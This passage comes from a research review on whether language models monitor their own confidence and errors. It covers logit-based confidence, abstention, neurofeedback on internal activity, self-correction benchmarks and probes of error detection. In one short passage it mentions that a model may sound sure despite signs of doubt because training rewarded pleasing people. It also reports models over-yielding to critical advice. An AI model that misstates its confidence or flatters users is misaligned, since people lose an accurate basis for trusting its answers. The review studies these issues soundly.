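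Qwen got 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons right and chose option A 65% of the time. The population ratio predicted its individual choices poorly, but the logit difference still showed the folded X-pattern and predicted accuracy among comparisons with similar ratios. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern more clearly. For Gemma, the effect of the logit difference hardly changed when the researchers added the exact ratio to the analysis, so grouping comparisons into coarse bands by ratio does not explain the effect.

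But in both models, the logit difference separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. A signal can have all the properties the theory predicts and still be a poor guide to which answers to trust, because the theory doesn't require the evidence to be good.

### Acting on the signal

In the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues also showed Qwen the image, the question and its own answer again. They told it to withhold the answer unless it thought the answer was at least 60% likely to be right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. Of those it gave, 99.95% were right, compared with 92.2% of all its answers.

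Kumaran and colleagues describe this policy as near-optimal, but that is true only of how Qwen ranked its answers. The answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, so a model that followed the 60% instruction would have given nearly all of them. They chose 60% because Qwen gave nearly every answer under looser instructions and withheld nearly every answer under stricter ones.

The logit difference predicted well which answers Qwen withheld, with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the strength of the stimulus. Adding strength to the logit difference raised the AUROC only to 0.843. Qwen's decisions agreed on 91.6% of trials with a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit differences, but two unrelated policies that each withheld 87.7% of answers would agree on 78% of trials. If the rule withheld as many answers as Qwen did, it would have withheld about a third of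 the answers Qwen gave.

### Where the pattern disappears

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Qwen and Gemini on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The models judged whether two groups of objects were equal in number, or whether a certain object was present, in images blurred to varying degrees. The logit difference improved predictions of accuracy over those based on blur alone, raising the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. It also improved predictions after the researchers controlled for factors such as the number of objects and how crowded the scene was, in every analysis they could run.

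But confidence in errors no longer fell as the images got clearer. It was about flat in three of the four analyses and rose in Qwen's counting task. Kumaran and colleagues do not count this against the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer and so isn't a strength in the theory's sense. Nobody knows, either, how the models combine evidence in such scenes.

That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. They also treat Gemma 3's flat line for contrast errors as neutral, so the pattern supports the theory when it appears but does not count against it when it is missing. So far, the evidence for this reading of the logits comes only from simple two-way choices.

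Research on people also suggests that a missing folded X-pattern is only weak evidence that a signal doesn't represent confidence. *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* shows that if an observer has some evidence about how difficult a trial is, its confidence can rise with stimulus strength even on errors. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, people judging moving dots were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger. The researchers' explanation is that strong motion leads to faster decisions, right or wrong, and people are more confident when they decide quickly.

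Finding the pattern also does not show that a system calculates the probability of being right. Hangya and colleagues simulated a t-test, a common statistical test, on two samples of 20 measurements and treated 1 minus its p-value as confidence. This quantity is not the probability of being right, but it produced the same pattern.

### Evidence or probability

A signal that rises steadily with the distance of the impression from zero will produce the folded X-pattern whether or not it is a probability. To test whether it is one, an experimenter has to change how reliable the evidence is. In the worked example, an impression of 2 gives a 98% chance of being right when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation doubles, the same impression gives an 84% chance. An observer that calculates probabilities would lower its confidence, while one that uses only the impression's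 distance from zero would not.

Kumaran and colleagues point out that their experiments can't distinguish between these observers, because they never varied reliability separately from strength. *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) made this kind of comparison in people. Across three experiments and 16 models, people's confidence was closer to the raw evidence than to a calculated probability.

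Language models may well resemble people here. The image classifiers that Shekhar and Rahnev tested became more confident but no more accurate when contrast and noise both rose, as one would expect of a system that uses raw evidence. Raising both in Qwen's contrast task would show whether its logits adjust for noise. If they don't, a user who calibrates the model's confidence on clean images can't rely on that calibration for noisy ones.

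### Emitting a signal and reading it

A model has to compute logits to choose an answer, so the difference between them exists whether or not the model uses it for anything else. The model uses this difference as a confidence signal only if it affects later processing, for example when the model writes a confidence rating.

The experiment in which Qwen withheld answers doesn't show whether the model had access to its first judgment. Qwen's decisions followed the earlier logit difference, but it saw the image and question again before deciding, so it could have judged the patches a second time and got much the same evidence.

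If a model's written confidence ratings simply reported its answer signal, they should separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the signal does. Kumaran compared the two in his follow-up on eight models. In the four that did not reason at length, log-probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings chosen from ten verbal confidence levels and 0.51 to 0.68 for ratings from 0 to 100. Log-probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what all three measures together could explain about correctness, while the written ratings typically added about 2%.

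Some of this loss may come from how models use the scale. On one set of exam questions, Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time, and ratings that almost never vary could not convey a signal even if the model had read it. But the ratings also help predict whether the model will later stand by its answer, so they are evidently more than a noisy copy of the answer signal. This fits the richer internal state that Kumaran and colleagues found in their four-phase study.

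### Giving a model feedback on its own activity

Another approach is to test directly whether a model can report on a chosen part of its own activity. In neurofeedback, an established neuroscience method, people see a signal computed from their own brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*.

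The experimenters first picked a direction in the model's activity. For each of up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, they measured how far the model's activity lay along that direction and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. The prompt listed the sentences with their labels but did not explain what the labels meant. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would earn a given label, or shift its activity towards a given label for a sentence the experimenters supplied.

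As it saw more examples, Llama 3.1 8B got better at predicting labels based on its internal activity along a given direction. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. The other directions were principal components, ranked by how much the activity varies along them, and the model did better with high-ranking components than with low-ranking ones. It did much worse than an ideal observer with direct access to the activity. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their activity.

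Control followed a similar pattern. When the models wrote their own sentences, their activity moved in the requested direction, and larger models generally had more control. The effect was much smaller, though still present, when the experimenters supplied the sentence.

The results for the moral direction have a simple alternative explanation. The labels follow the content of the sentences, so anyone who reads the list can work out that kind acts get a 1 and cruel ones a 0. A model can then produce the right activity by writing a kind sentence, without knowing anything about that activity. This explanation works less well for principal components with no obvious meaning, but a different model might still learn those labels from the same examples. Comparing the two models would show whether a model has any advantage on its own activity. Ji-An and colleagues don't claim to have found abilities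 beyond ordinary learning from examples.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version. The researchers told a model to maximise a score while repeating the same sentence for 50 turns. The score, from 0 to 100, came from a probe on the model's activity that estimated, for example, how positive the sentence was. The prompt did not reveal this, and the text never changed, so someone reading the conversation could not tell what the score measured. The score rewarded positive activity in one condition, rewarded negative activity in another, and was random in a third.

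A model that controlled its activity would end with more positive activity when the score rewarded positive activity than when it rewarded negative activity. This difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 tests on four models, but the effects were all small (below 0.5 on Cohen's scale). More than half of the 45 came from the sentiment sentences, where the difference may arise without control. A high score is good news, and good news earlier in a conversation may make the activity more positive. This reaction would reinforce itself when the score rewards positive activity, but not when it rewards negative activity.

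A failure in this test is also hard to interpret. Aoki and colleagues accept that it doesn't show models lack the ability, and a model has little room to vary its activity when the text is fixed. They also tested control of that activity, which is more demanding than reading it, just as a person may know that her heart is racing but be unable to slow it.

None of these experiments used confidence, though Ji-An and colleagues list confidence judgments among the extensions still to try. An experiment could use the logit difference to mark each answered question in the prompt "high" or "low", then have the model label its answers to new questions. Because hard questions often look hard, a nearly identical model should get the same labeled examples, a comparison that Song, Mahowald and Hu recommend for other tests of self-knowledge. To show self-knowledge, the model would have to label its own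 answers more accurately than the other model labels them.

Researchers could also change the signal itself and see whether the report changes. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for beliefs, in which researchers used labelled examples to teach Gemma and Llama models to report which belief dominated their internal activity. Altering that activity changed the reports. To test confidence, researchers would have to weaken the evidence for an answer inside the network while keeping the question and answer the same, then ask for a confidence rating. A lower rating would show that the model's report depends on the signal. It would not answer Carruthers's objection to the monkey experiments, because the model might only have become less sure which patch had the higher contrast, without representing anything about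 itself.

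## Do language models notice their own mistakes after answering?

People often know, without being told, that an answer they have just given is wrong. In 1966 the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt had people press keys quickly in response to signals. They corrected their mistakes without any error signal, faster than they made ordinary correct responses. Corrections that fast cannot come from starting the decision again, so the right response was probably already being prepared when they pressed the wrong key.

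Brain recordings fit this explanation. Electrodes over the front of the head pick up a negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second of a wrong key press. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen proposed in 2004 that it reflects conflict between two responses, because the brain keeps processing the stimulus after the key press and activates the correct response while the wrong one is still active.

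### Changes of mind

Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues (2009) in which such corrections were visible. People reported the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards a target about 20 cm away on the left or right. On some trials they started towards one target and then veered to the other. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so people saw no new evidence after their first choice. Yet they switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. On trials where they switched, the motion had first favoured the initial choice and then, just before the hand moved, the other one. The brain seems to have finished processing this late evidence only after the hand had started moving.

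*An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed* gives human figures for comparison with machines. Participants got 66.95% of their first responses right and changed their minds on 23.91% of trials. They corrected an error on 18.53% of trials and changed a correct response to a wrong one on 5.38%, so 80.10% of their final responses were right. They therefore corrected about 56% of their errors and abandoned about 8% of their correct responses.

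Late evidence does not explain every change of mind. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found that most changes in their motion task followed unusually slow first responses, and they suggest that a distinct mechanism produces these changes. In *Changing our minds about changes of mind*, Fleming (2016) also says that two rival theories of why people reverse a decision may both be correct.

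### Confidence below chance

In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, an observer can believe that its last response was probably wrong, which is impossible in a first-order model. Suppose an observer judges whether dots are drifting right or left, and the two directions are equally likely. It presses "right" if a number, X, is above zero. It then rates its confidence using a second number, Y, and the key it pressed, without knowing X. Both numbers average +1 when the dots drift right and −1 when they drift left, with a standard deviation of 1, and their noise is correlated.

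By Bayes' rule, its confidence after pressing "right" is

R / (R + L),

where R is the probability of getting both this Y and a "right" press if the dots really drifted right, and L is the same probability if they drifted left. With a correlation of 0.6, the results are as follows.

| Y | Chance of rightward motion, judged from Y alone | Confidence after pressing "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 92% |
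| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| −1 | 12% | 34% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% |

In the last two rows, the observer believes it has made a mistake. The key press still raises its confidence in every row, because the press carries information about X that Y lacks. Such an observer can therefore detect its errors while still leaning towards what it has already chosen. An observer whose Y is better than its X can also have an M-ratio above 1.

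A language model asked to check its answer is in a somewhat similar position, because the answer is now part of the text it reads. The model can treat the answer as evidence or evaluate it from scratch.

### Asking models to check their work

In 2023 several groups reported that language models improved when they reviewed their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of the improvement to how the groups ran their tests. Some had stopped the review once the model's answer matched the known correct one, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with and without this use of the correct answer. In each round the model criticised its answer and then answered again.

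| Model | Task | First answer | After two rounds without help | After review that stopped at a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The gains in the last column are weak evidence of self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the remaining options each time it was told it was wrong, it would have reached about 88% after two rounds, close to its actual 89.7%.

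When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without help, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also point out that a review takes extra model calls, which researchers could use in other ways. On school maths, GPT-3.5 scored 88.2% when it was asked each question nine times and the most common answer was taken, but 83.0% when copies of the model debated using nine responses.

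These models are more than three years old, and the finding concerns prompted review, not models trained to check themselves.

### The same mistake from two sources

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. To distinguish these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model replied. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial sums to faulty steps in long solutions.

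Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 30% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%, so the models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data with few examples of self-correction. The typical example in the ordinary fine-tuning collections Tsui examined contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two collections written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama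 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model collections reduced its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. On the macro average across the three datasets, DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 57% of the errors in its own reply without help and 90% after "Wait", close to the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, R1.

It's less clear that the models treat errors in their own replies differently because the errors are their own. An error in the user's message also comes before a new reply, whereas an error in the model's reply may come where the reply would normally end. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of whose message contains the error from the effect of where the error falls, and makes claims only about the model's role in the conversation.

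The size of the blind spot also depends on using planted errors, many of which the model would never have made. When Tsui presented models with their own errors as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Most of a model's real errors may therefore come from a lack of knowledge. Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the benchmark cannot measure how often "Wait" would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one.

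Words like "wait" in a reasoning model's output are also weak evidence that it has noticed a mistake, since training can teach a model to write them habitually. Liu and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models reinforced their errors by reflecting on their answers.

### Sticking to an answer and giving it up

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model can see its first answer. They recorded the model's answer and confidence, then hid the answer so that the model had no memory of it, which allowed a comparison that is impossible with people.

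Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt repeated the question, with the model's first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". This prompt also included advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and the prompt listed the adviser's accuracy as between 50% and 100%. Gemma then gave its final answer.

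Gemma changed its answer on 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and on 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points.

The second-order model predicts some increase in confidence, because a person's own choice reveals something about the evidence behind it. However, Gemma could work out the answer again from the same question, so seeing its first answer should have given it very little new information. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, but showing the answer made it overconfident.

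The researchers tested several explanations, including that Gemma simply copied the visible answer. In a simple task of picking the even number, they replaced its answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, which simple copying would not produce. When they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, the effect of seeing the answer disappeared, with changes on 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Both this result and Tsui's suggest that a model treats text differently when the conversation presents it as its own.

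Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%,

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, a fall of that size would leave it at about 37%, and it would switch. Agreement had almost exactly the right effect, at 1.095 times the ideal.

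Even when the prompt said that the adviser was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, Gemma had an even chance of abandoning a hidden answer that it had been 77% sure of. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (18.1% of the time, against 42.6% when it was hidden), but the researchers could not compare its confidence with the ideal because they had no access to its probabilities.

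These results make it harder to interpret any test that asks a model to reconsider. The model may keep its answer only because that answer is already in its context, or change it because the request suggests that something is wrong.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman also hides a model's first answer, but tests whether the model can tell what that answer was. The task is like retaking an exam after forgetting what you wrote, with a list of the questions you got wrong. A good strategy is to notice which answer comes to mind for each of those questions and give a different one.

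In the Second Chance Game, the model first answers a set of questions in separate conversations. It then sees a question again with its earlier answer blanked out, and is told that the answer was incorrect, even if it was right, and that it should choose a different one. To succeed, the model only has to change its answer.

A model may change its answer just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, in which the prompt said the model's response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. The score is the rate at which the model changes its answers in the game minus the rate in the neutral version, divided by the largest possible difference. For example, a model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 0.38.

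Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better. But a model could raise its score without knowing its earlier answer. Ackerman tested three ways this could happen, using multiple-choice questions and the 12 model versions whose token probabilities were available.

| Rival strategy | Test | Result that counts against the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Accuracy in the game on questions the model had first got wrong | Accuracy above chance |
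| Choose an implausible option | Which option the model switches to | It favours the option that it had ranked second |
| Add random noise to the decision | Entropy of the answer probabilities | Entropy no higher than in the first round |

The tests work best together. For example, the second test cannot rule out noise, because noise would also tend to push a model from its first choice to its second. The third test is needed to rule it out.

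Nearly all the models passed the first test. Several failed the second, and several others, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3, failed the third because they had higher entropy in the game. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all three tests on both the GPQA science questions and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. The models with higher entropy may have been adding noise, or the blanked-out answer in the prompt may have confused them. Confusion is a less likely explanation for most of them, because their entropy was not higher in the neutral version, which also blanks out the answer.

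Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. A model that could not tell what its first answer was and guessed among four options would change it 75% of the time, and every model was well below that rate. Models also changed their answers more often when they had been less certain at first. This would be expected if they could not tell which answer they had given, since a model that could predict its own answer would avoid it however sure it had been. The pattern of successes across models also differed from that in the Delegate Game.

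The game tests whether the model can predict its own answer and avoid it. It does not measure error detection, because the prompt tells the model that it was wrong.

### A signal just after the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested error detection in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. In a separate prompt, it then saw each question with its own answer, judged whether the answer was correct, and answered again. The researchers always took the model's most probable token, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

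Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. About 85% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The researchers report a d′ of 1.67 and a criterion of −1.34, which reflects a strong bias toward judging its answers correct.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on its first answer to 79.2% on its second. The reported statistical test implies that it corrected about 310 wrong answers (around 17% of its errors) and changed about 40 right answers to wrong ones (under 1% of its right answers). People in the brightness task corrected 56% of their errors and changed 8% of their right answers to wrong ones, but they had extra evidence from the stimulus, whereas Gemma had only the same question and its first answer.

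Gemma's verbal confidence predicted which answers it would reject when asked to check them much better than the log-probability of the answers did. Among wrong answers, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, while log-probability was no better than chance (0.48). Kumaran and colleagues also trained linear probes on the network's activity at the line break just after the answer. Because a language model processes text from left to right, this activity cannot depend on the later request to check the answer. The probes predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.908 for the best combination of outward signals. Gemma therefore evaluates its answers to some extent before it is asked to.

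They then tested whether Gemma uses this activity. Scrambling the model's representation of the answer's tokens reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activity only at the line break raised d′ back to 0.89. But removing the activity at the line break while leaving the answer intact had no effect, so the model can also get the same information through the last token of the answer.

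Kumaran and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a second-order system, in which the evaluation is partly independent of the process that produced the answer. The evidence that some evaluation happens after the answer is strong, but the evidence that it is second-order is weaker. A first-order process that kept running as the model reread its answer could also produce a verdict that the original log-probability does not predict. Log-probability also depends on wording, so it does not fully measure the evidence behind the first answer.

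The probe's 0.986 measures how well it predicts what Gemma would say about its answer, not whether the answer was right. Kumaran found in his follow-up that the two can differ.

The researchers' most unusual finding is that, when Gemma changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted slightly better than chance whether the new one would be right, with an AUROC of 0.61 on 856 answers. The new answer was right only about a third of the time, and none of Gemma's outward signals predicted when. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 for a small Qwen model, and 0.86 for Gemma on a task of judging how two sentences relate. If this holds up, the model's activity after an answer contains some information about whether it could find a better one.

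### Detecting, locating and repairing

To correct an answer, a model may have to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake, and repair it. Locating the mistake hardly matters for a one-word trivia answer, but in a long calculation the first wrong step may come well before the answer. Tyen and colleagues found that language models could not find the mistakes in their own reasoning but could often correct them when given the location.

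*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models detect errors in their solutions to maths problems separately from whether they repair them. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters wrote out their solutions step by step, and after each step rated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each solution. Theron checked 30 of these judgments by hand, and 28 matched exactly.

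The models' confidence hardly changed when they made a mistake. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that the solution was on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated steps before the first error from later ones with AUROCs of only 0.500 to 0.561. The comparison has to hold position fixed because later steps are more likely to follow an error, so step number alone reached an AUROC of about 0.7.

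To test whether models repair their mistakes, Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, inserted a confidence rating of either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same after correct steps, to see how often a low rating would make a correct solution go wrong. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

| Model | After a wrong step, rated 95% | After a wrong step, rated 10% | After a right step, rated 95% | After a right step, rated 10% |
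|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low rating helped every model recover from mistakes, but it also made every model ruin some correct solutions. If a low rating gains G points after wrong steps and loses L points after right ones, it helps overall only if more than L / (G + L) of the low-rated steps are wrong. This threshold is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, for Llama, 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

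Theron concludes that detection is the main obstacle. This seems right for these models, but they were also poor at repair. Even when the prompt stated that a particular step contained an error, no model recovered more than 43% of the time. The models also didn't have to locate the error themselves, because Theron placed the low rating exactly at the mistake. None of the four models was trained to reason at length, so larger reasoning models may well do better at detecting, locating and repairing mistakes.

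Going back over a solution is not evidence that a model has detected a mistake. Llama and Phi-4 were instructed to re-examine earlier steps whenever their confidence fell below 50%. Llama did so in 92.3% of cases after a wrong step and 91.7% after a right one, while Phi-4 did so in 83.5% of cases after either. The models went back because their confidence rating was low, and whether the step was wrong made almost no difference.

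### What a fair test has to control

The prompt should not hint that the answer is wrong, and even small changes in wording matter. When Huang and colleagues tried three requests for review on GPT-4 Turbo, its accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 84.0% to between 74.5% and 81.5% after one round, depending on the request. "Wait", a low confidence rating and a critical adviser all give the model information about its answer, so a correction that follows one of them is at most evidence that the model can fix a mistake, not that it noticed the mistake on its own.

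The test also has to include right answers, in the proportion in which the model normally gives them, and count the ones it spoils. If a model corrects a share r of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers, its accuracy changes by

(share wrong × r) − (share right × s).

People in the brightness task started at 67% accuracy, corrected 56% of their wrong answers and spoilt 8% of their right ones, for a gain of 13 points. A model that corrected and spoilt answers at the same rates but started at 95.5%, as GPT-4 did on school maths, would lose about 5 points, because it would have few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. A fall in accuracy after review therefore does not by itself show that a model cannot detect its errors. Researchers should report the share of wrong answers corrected (r) and the share of right answers spoilt (s) separately, or report d′ and criterion,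 as Kumaran and colleagues did.

Tests should use the model's own errors, because planted ones are easier to catch. When Gemma judged answers it had not produced, its d′ ranged from 2.57 for plausible wrong answers to 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.67 for its own answers. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a model's own wrong answers are the ones it found most convincing. To test whether authorship also matters, researchers can show the model the same answer twice, labeled once as its own and once as another model's, as Kumaran and Fleming's group did with city latitudes.

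Finally, a model can pass all of these controls by solving the problem again and comparing the results. This is a useful way to catch mistakes, but it is not privileged access. To show privileged access, the model would have to catch more of its own mistakes than a nearly identical model does when checking the same answers.

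## Which assumptions of the human and animal tests hold for a machine?

Tests that psychologists designed for people can overestimate or underestimate an AI system's abilities, because they may not suit a nonhuman subject. Voudouris (2025) notes in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that researchers who study animals have faced this problem for decades. Every test makes assumptions, for example that the subject wants the reward, or that it answers before it judges its answer. Some of these assumptions hold better for a language model than for a monkey, and others fail.

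### Understanding the payoffs

A monkey learns what the decline key does by pressing it and getting the lesser food. Before the test begins, the experimenter can be fairly sure that the monkey understands the payoffs and wants the better one. A language model reads the rules in a prompt and receives no reward for its choices, so its poor choices are harder to interpret. When You and colleagues found models paying for help at a loss, they needed a further experiment to show that the models mostly struggled with the arithmetic involving the price.

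Instructions also have an advantage, because they let researchers test a model without giving it feedback. The model then can't learn by trial and error during the test which questions bring low rewards, which is how sceptics explain many animals' choices. But post-training gives the model habits that can look like confidence or doubt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* gives two possible reasons for confident wrong answers. The model may fail to recognise that the answer is wrong, or it may have signs that the answer is doubtful but sound sure anyway because its training rewarded pleasing people. Outside researchers usually know much less about how a company trained its model than experimenters know about a laboratory animal's training, which they design themselves.

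Researchers can also train a model on its own results, which is closer to what happens in the animal tests. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. On question categories left out of training, the untrained models' written estimates correlated at only 0.04 with that probability. After training, a probe on the models' internal activity reached 0.73.

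The trained models had learned two different things. On arithmetic, where the new questions were much like the old ones, their predictions followed the probability of being right. On new topics in science and medicine, the predictions were closer to the model's output consistency, which is how strongly it favours any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the M options. Suppose there are four options and a model gives 90% to a wrong one and splits the rest evenly. Its consistency is 0.69, but its probability of being right is only 3%. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic the figures were 0.84 and 0.99. On the medical questions the model never predicted a chance of success below 25%, which is what guessing would give, although it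 reliably chose the same wrong answer on many of them.

Animal researchers use new stimuli to tell a learned association from a more general ability. By that standard, only the ability to track consistency was general here. Consistency is a reasonable guide to a competent model's accuracy, but it can't be used to detect a mistake the model makes every time.

### Imitation instead of association

The simplest explanation for success on metacognition tests is that an animal has associated certain stimuli with poor rewards, or that a language model is imitating how people write about hard questions.

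Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, raise this possibility after giving people and chatbots the same five tasks. They use the psychologist Asher Koriat's division of the cues behind human confidence into three kinds. Intrinsic cues are features of the task, such as how hard a word is to memorise. Extrinsic cues come from the conditions, such as a word's place in a list. Mnemonic cues come from doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind. Cash and colleagues think that chatbots almost certainly use intrinsic cues and lack mnemonic ones, because they take mnemonic cues to require feelings. That seems too quick, because consistency in the models that Yax and colleagues trained, and the confidence signal that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma just before it answers, could serve the same function as a mnemonic cue whether or not the model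 feels anything.

If a model only imitated people, its confidence should follow theirs even on questions where the two make different mistakes. Data from Cash and colleagues allow a rough check. On 22 trivia questions, no model's accuracy correlated significantly with people's accuracy from question to question. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence correlated with people's confidence at 0.46, while the correlations for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku were below 0.2 and not significant. So imitation may explain part of Sonnet's confidence, though 22 questions is very few. A task in which participants guessed what sketches depicted can't distinguish imitation from self-monitoring, because people and ChatGPT found the same sketches hard and either process would make their confidence agree.

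New stimuli control less well for imitation than for association, because a model can recognise from a new question's wording that it is the kind people find hard. Tests in which a model learns invented facts are therefore more useful for machines than new trivia questions.

### Trials without fatigue or memory

People and animals get tired, and their earlier trials affect their later ones. A model that answers each question in a new conversation has neither problem, so the assumption that trials are independent holds better for it than for people or animals.

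The assumption that trials are independent holds only if the researcher starts a new conversation for each one. Cash and colleagues instead had the chatbots play whole games, including practice questions with feedback, because they wanted to ask about overall performance afterwards. A chatbot can look back on its performance only if its earlier answers are still in the conversation. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists memory and training history among the ways in which artificial agents differ fundamentally from living subjects, even though they are fluent in human language. It concludes more broadly that researchers must test the setting in which people use a model as well as the model itself.

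### One subject or a hundred

In a psychology experiment, 100 participants are a sample of a larger population. Running GPT-4o 100 times is more like having one person take the same test 100 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. After the trivia game, people's estimates of their own scores had a standard deviation of 3.78 questions, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o. With about 100 estimates from each, GPT-4o's average looks more than five times as precise, but that precision applies only to that model with that prompt. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent in the way that people are.

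Servajean and Servajean treat each model as a single subject with many trials, so their data can support claims about how one model handles sentences of a certain kind. With 10,000 trials, however, even trivial differences become statistically significant. They therefore set a range of differences too small to matter in practice, and call a difference significant without qualification only if it falls clearly outside that range. A claim about language models in general requires testing many models, and models that learned from similar text are not independent.

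The choice also affects how researchers compute the type 2 AUROC. Cash and colleagues calculated it both by pooling everyone's answers and by averaging separate scores for each person or run. Pooling can hide good monitoring if one person's 70% means the same as another's 90%. On questions about an unnamed university, Gemini scored 0.58 and people scored 0.52 in the pooled data, but both scored 0.57 with averaging. Differences in how people use the scale may not fully explain why the two methods disagree, because averaging also raised Haiku's score on the trivia questions from 0.48 to 0.57, and all of its runs came from one model.

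### Reasoning before the rating

Confidence tests assume that the subject first answers and then judges the answer. This fits a model that writes only a multiple-choice letter and then a confidence rating, but it fits a reasoning model badly, which may propose an answer, doubt it and replace it before giving the answer that the researcher records.

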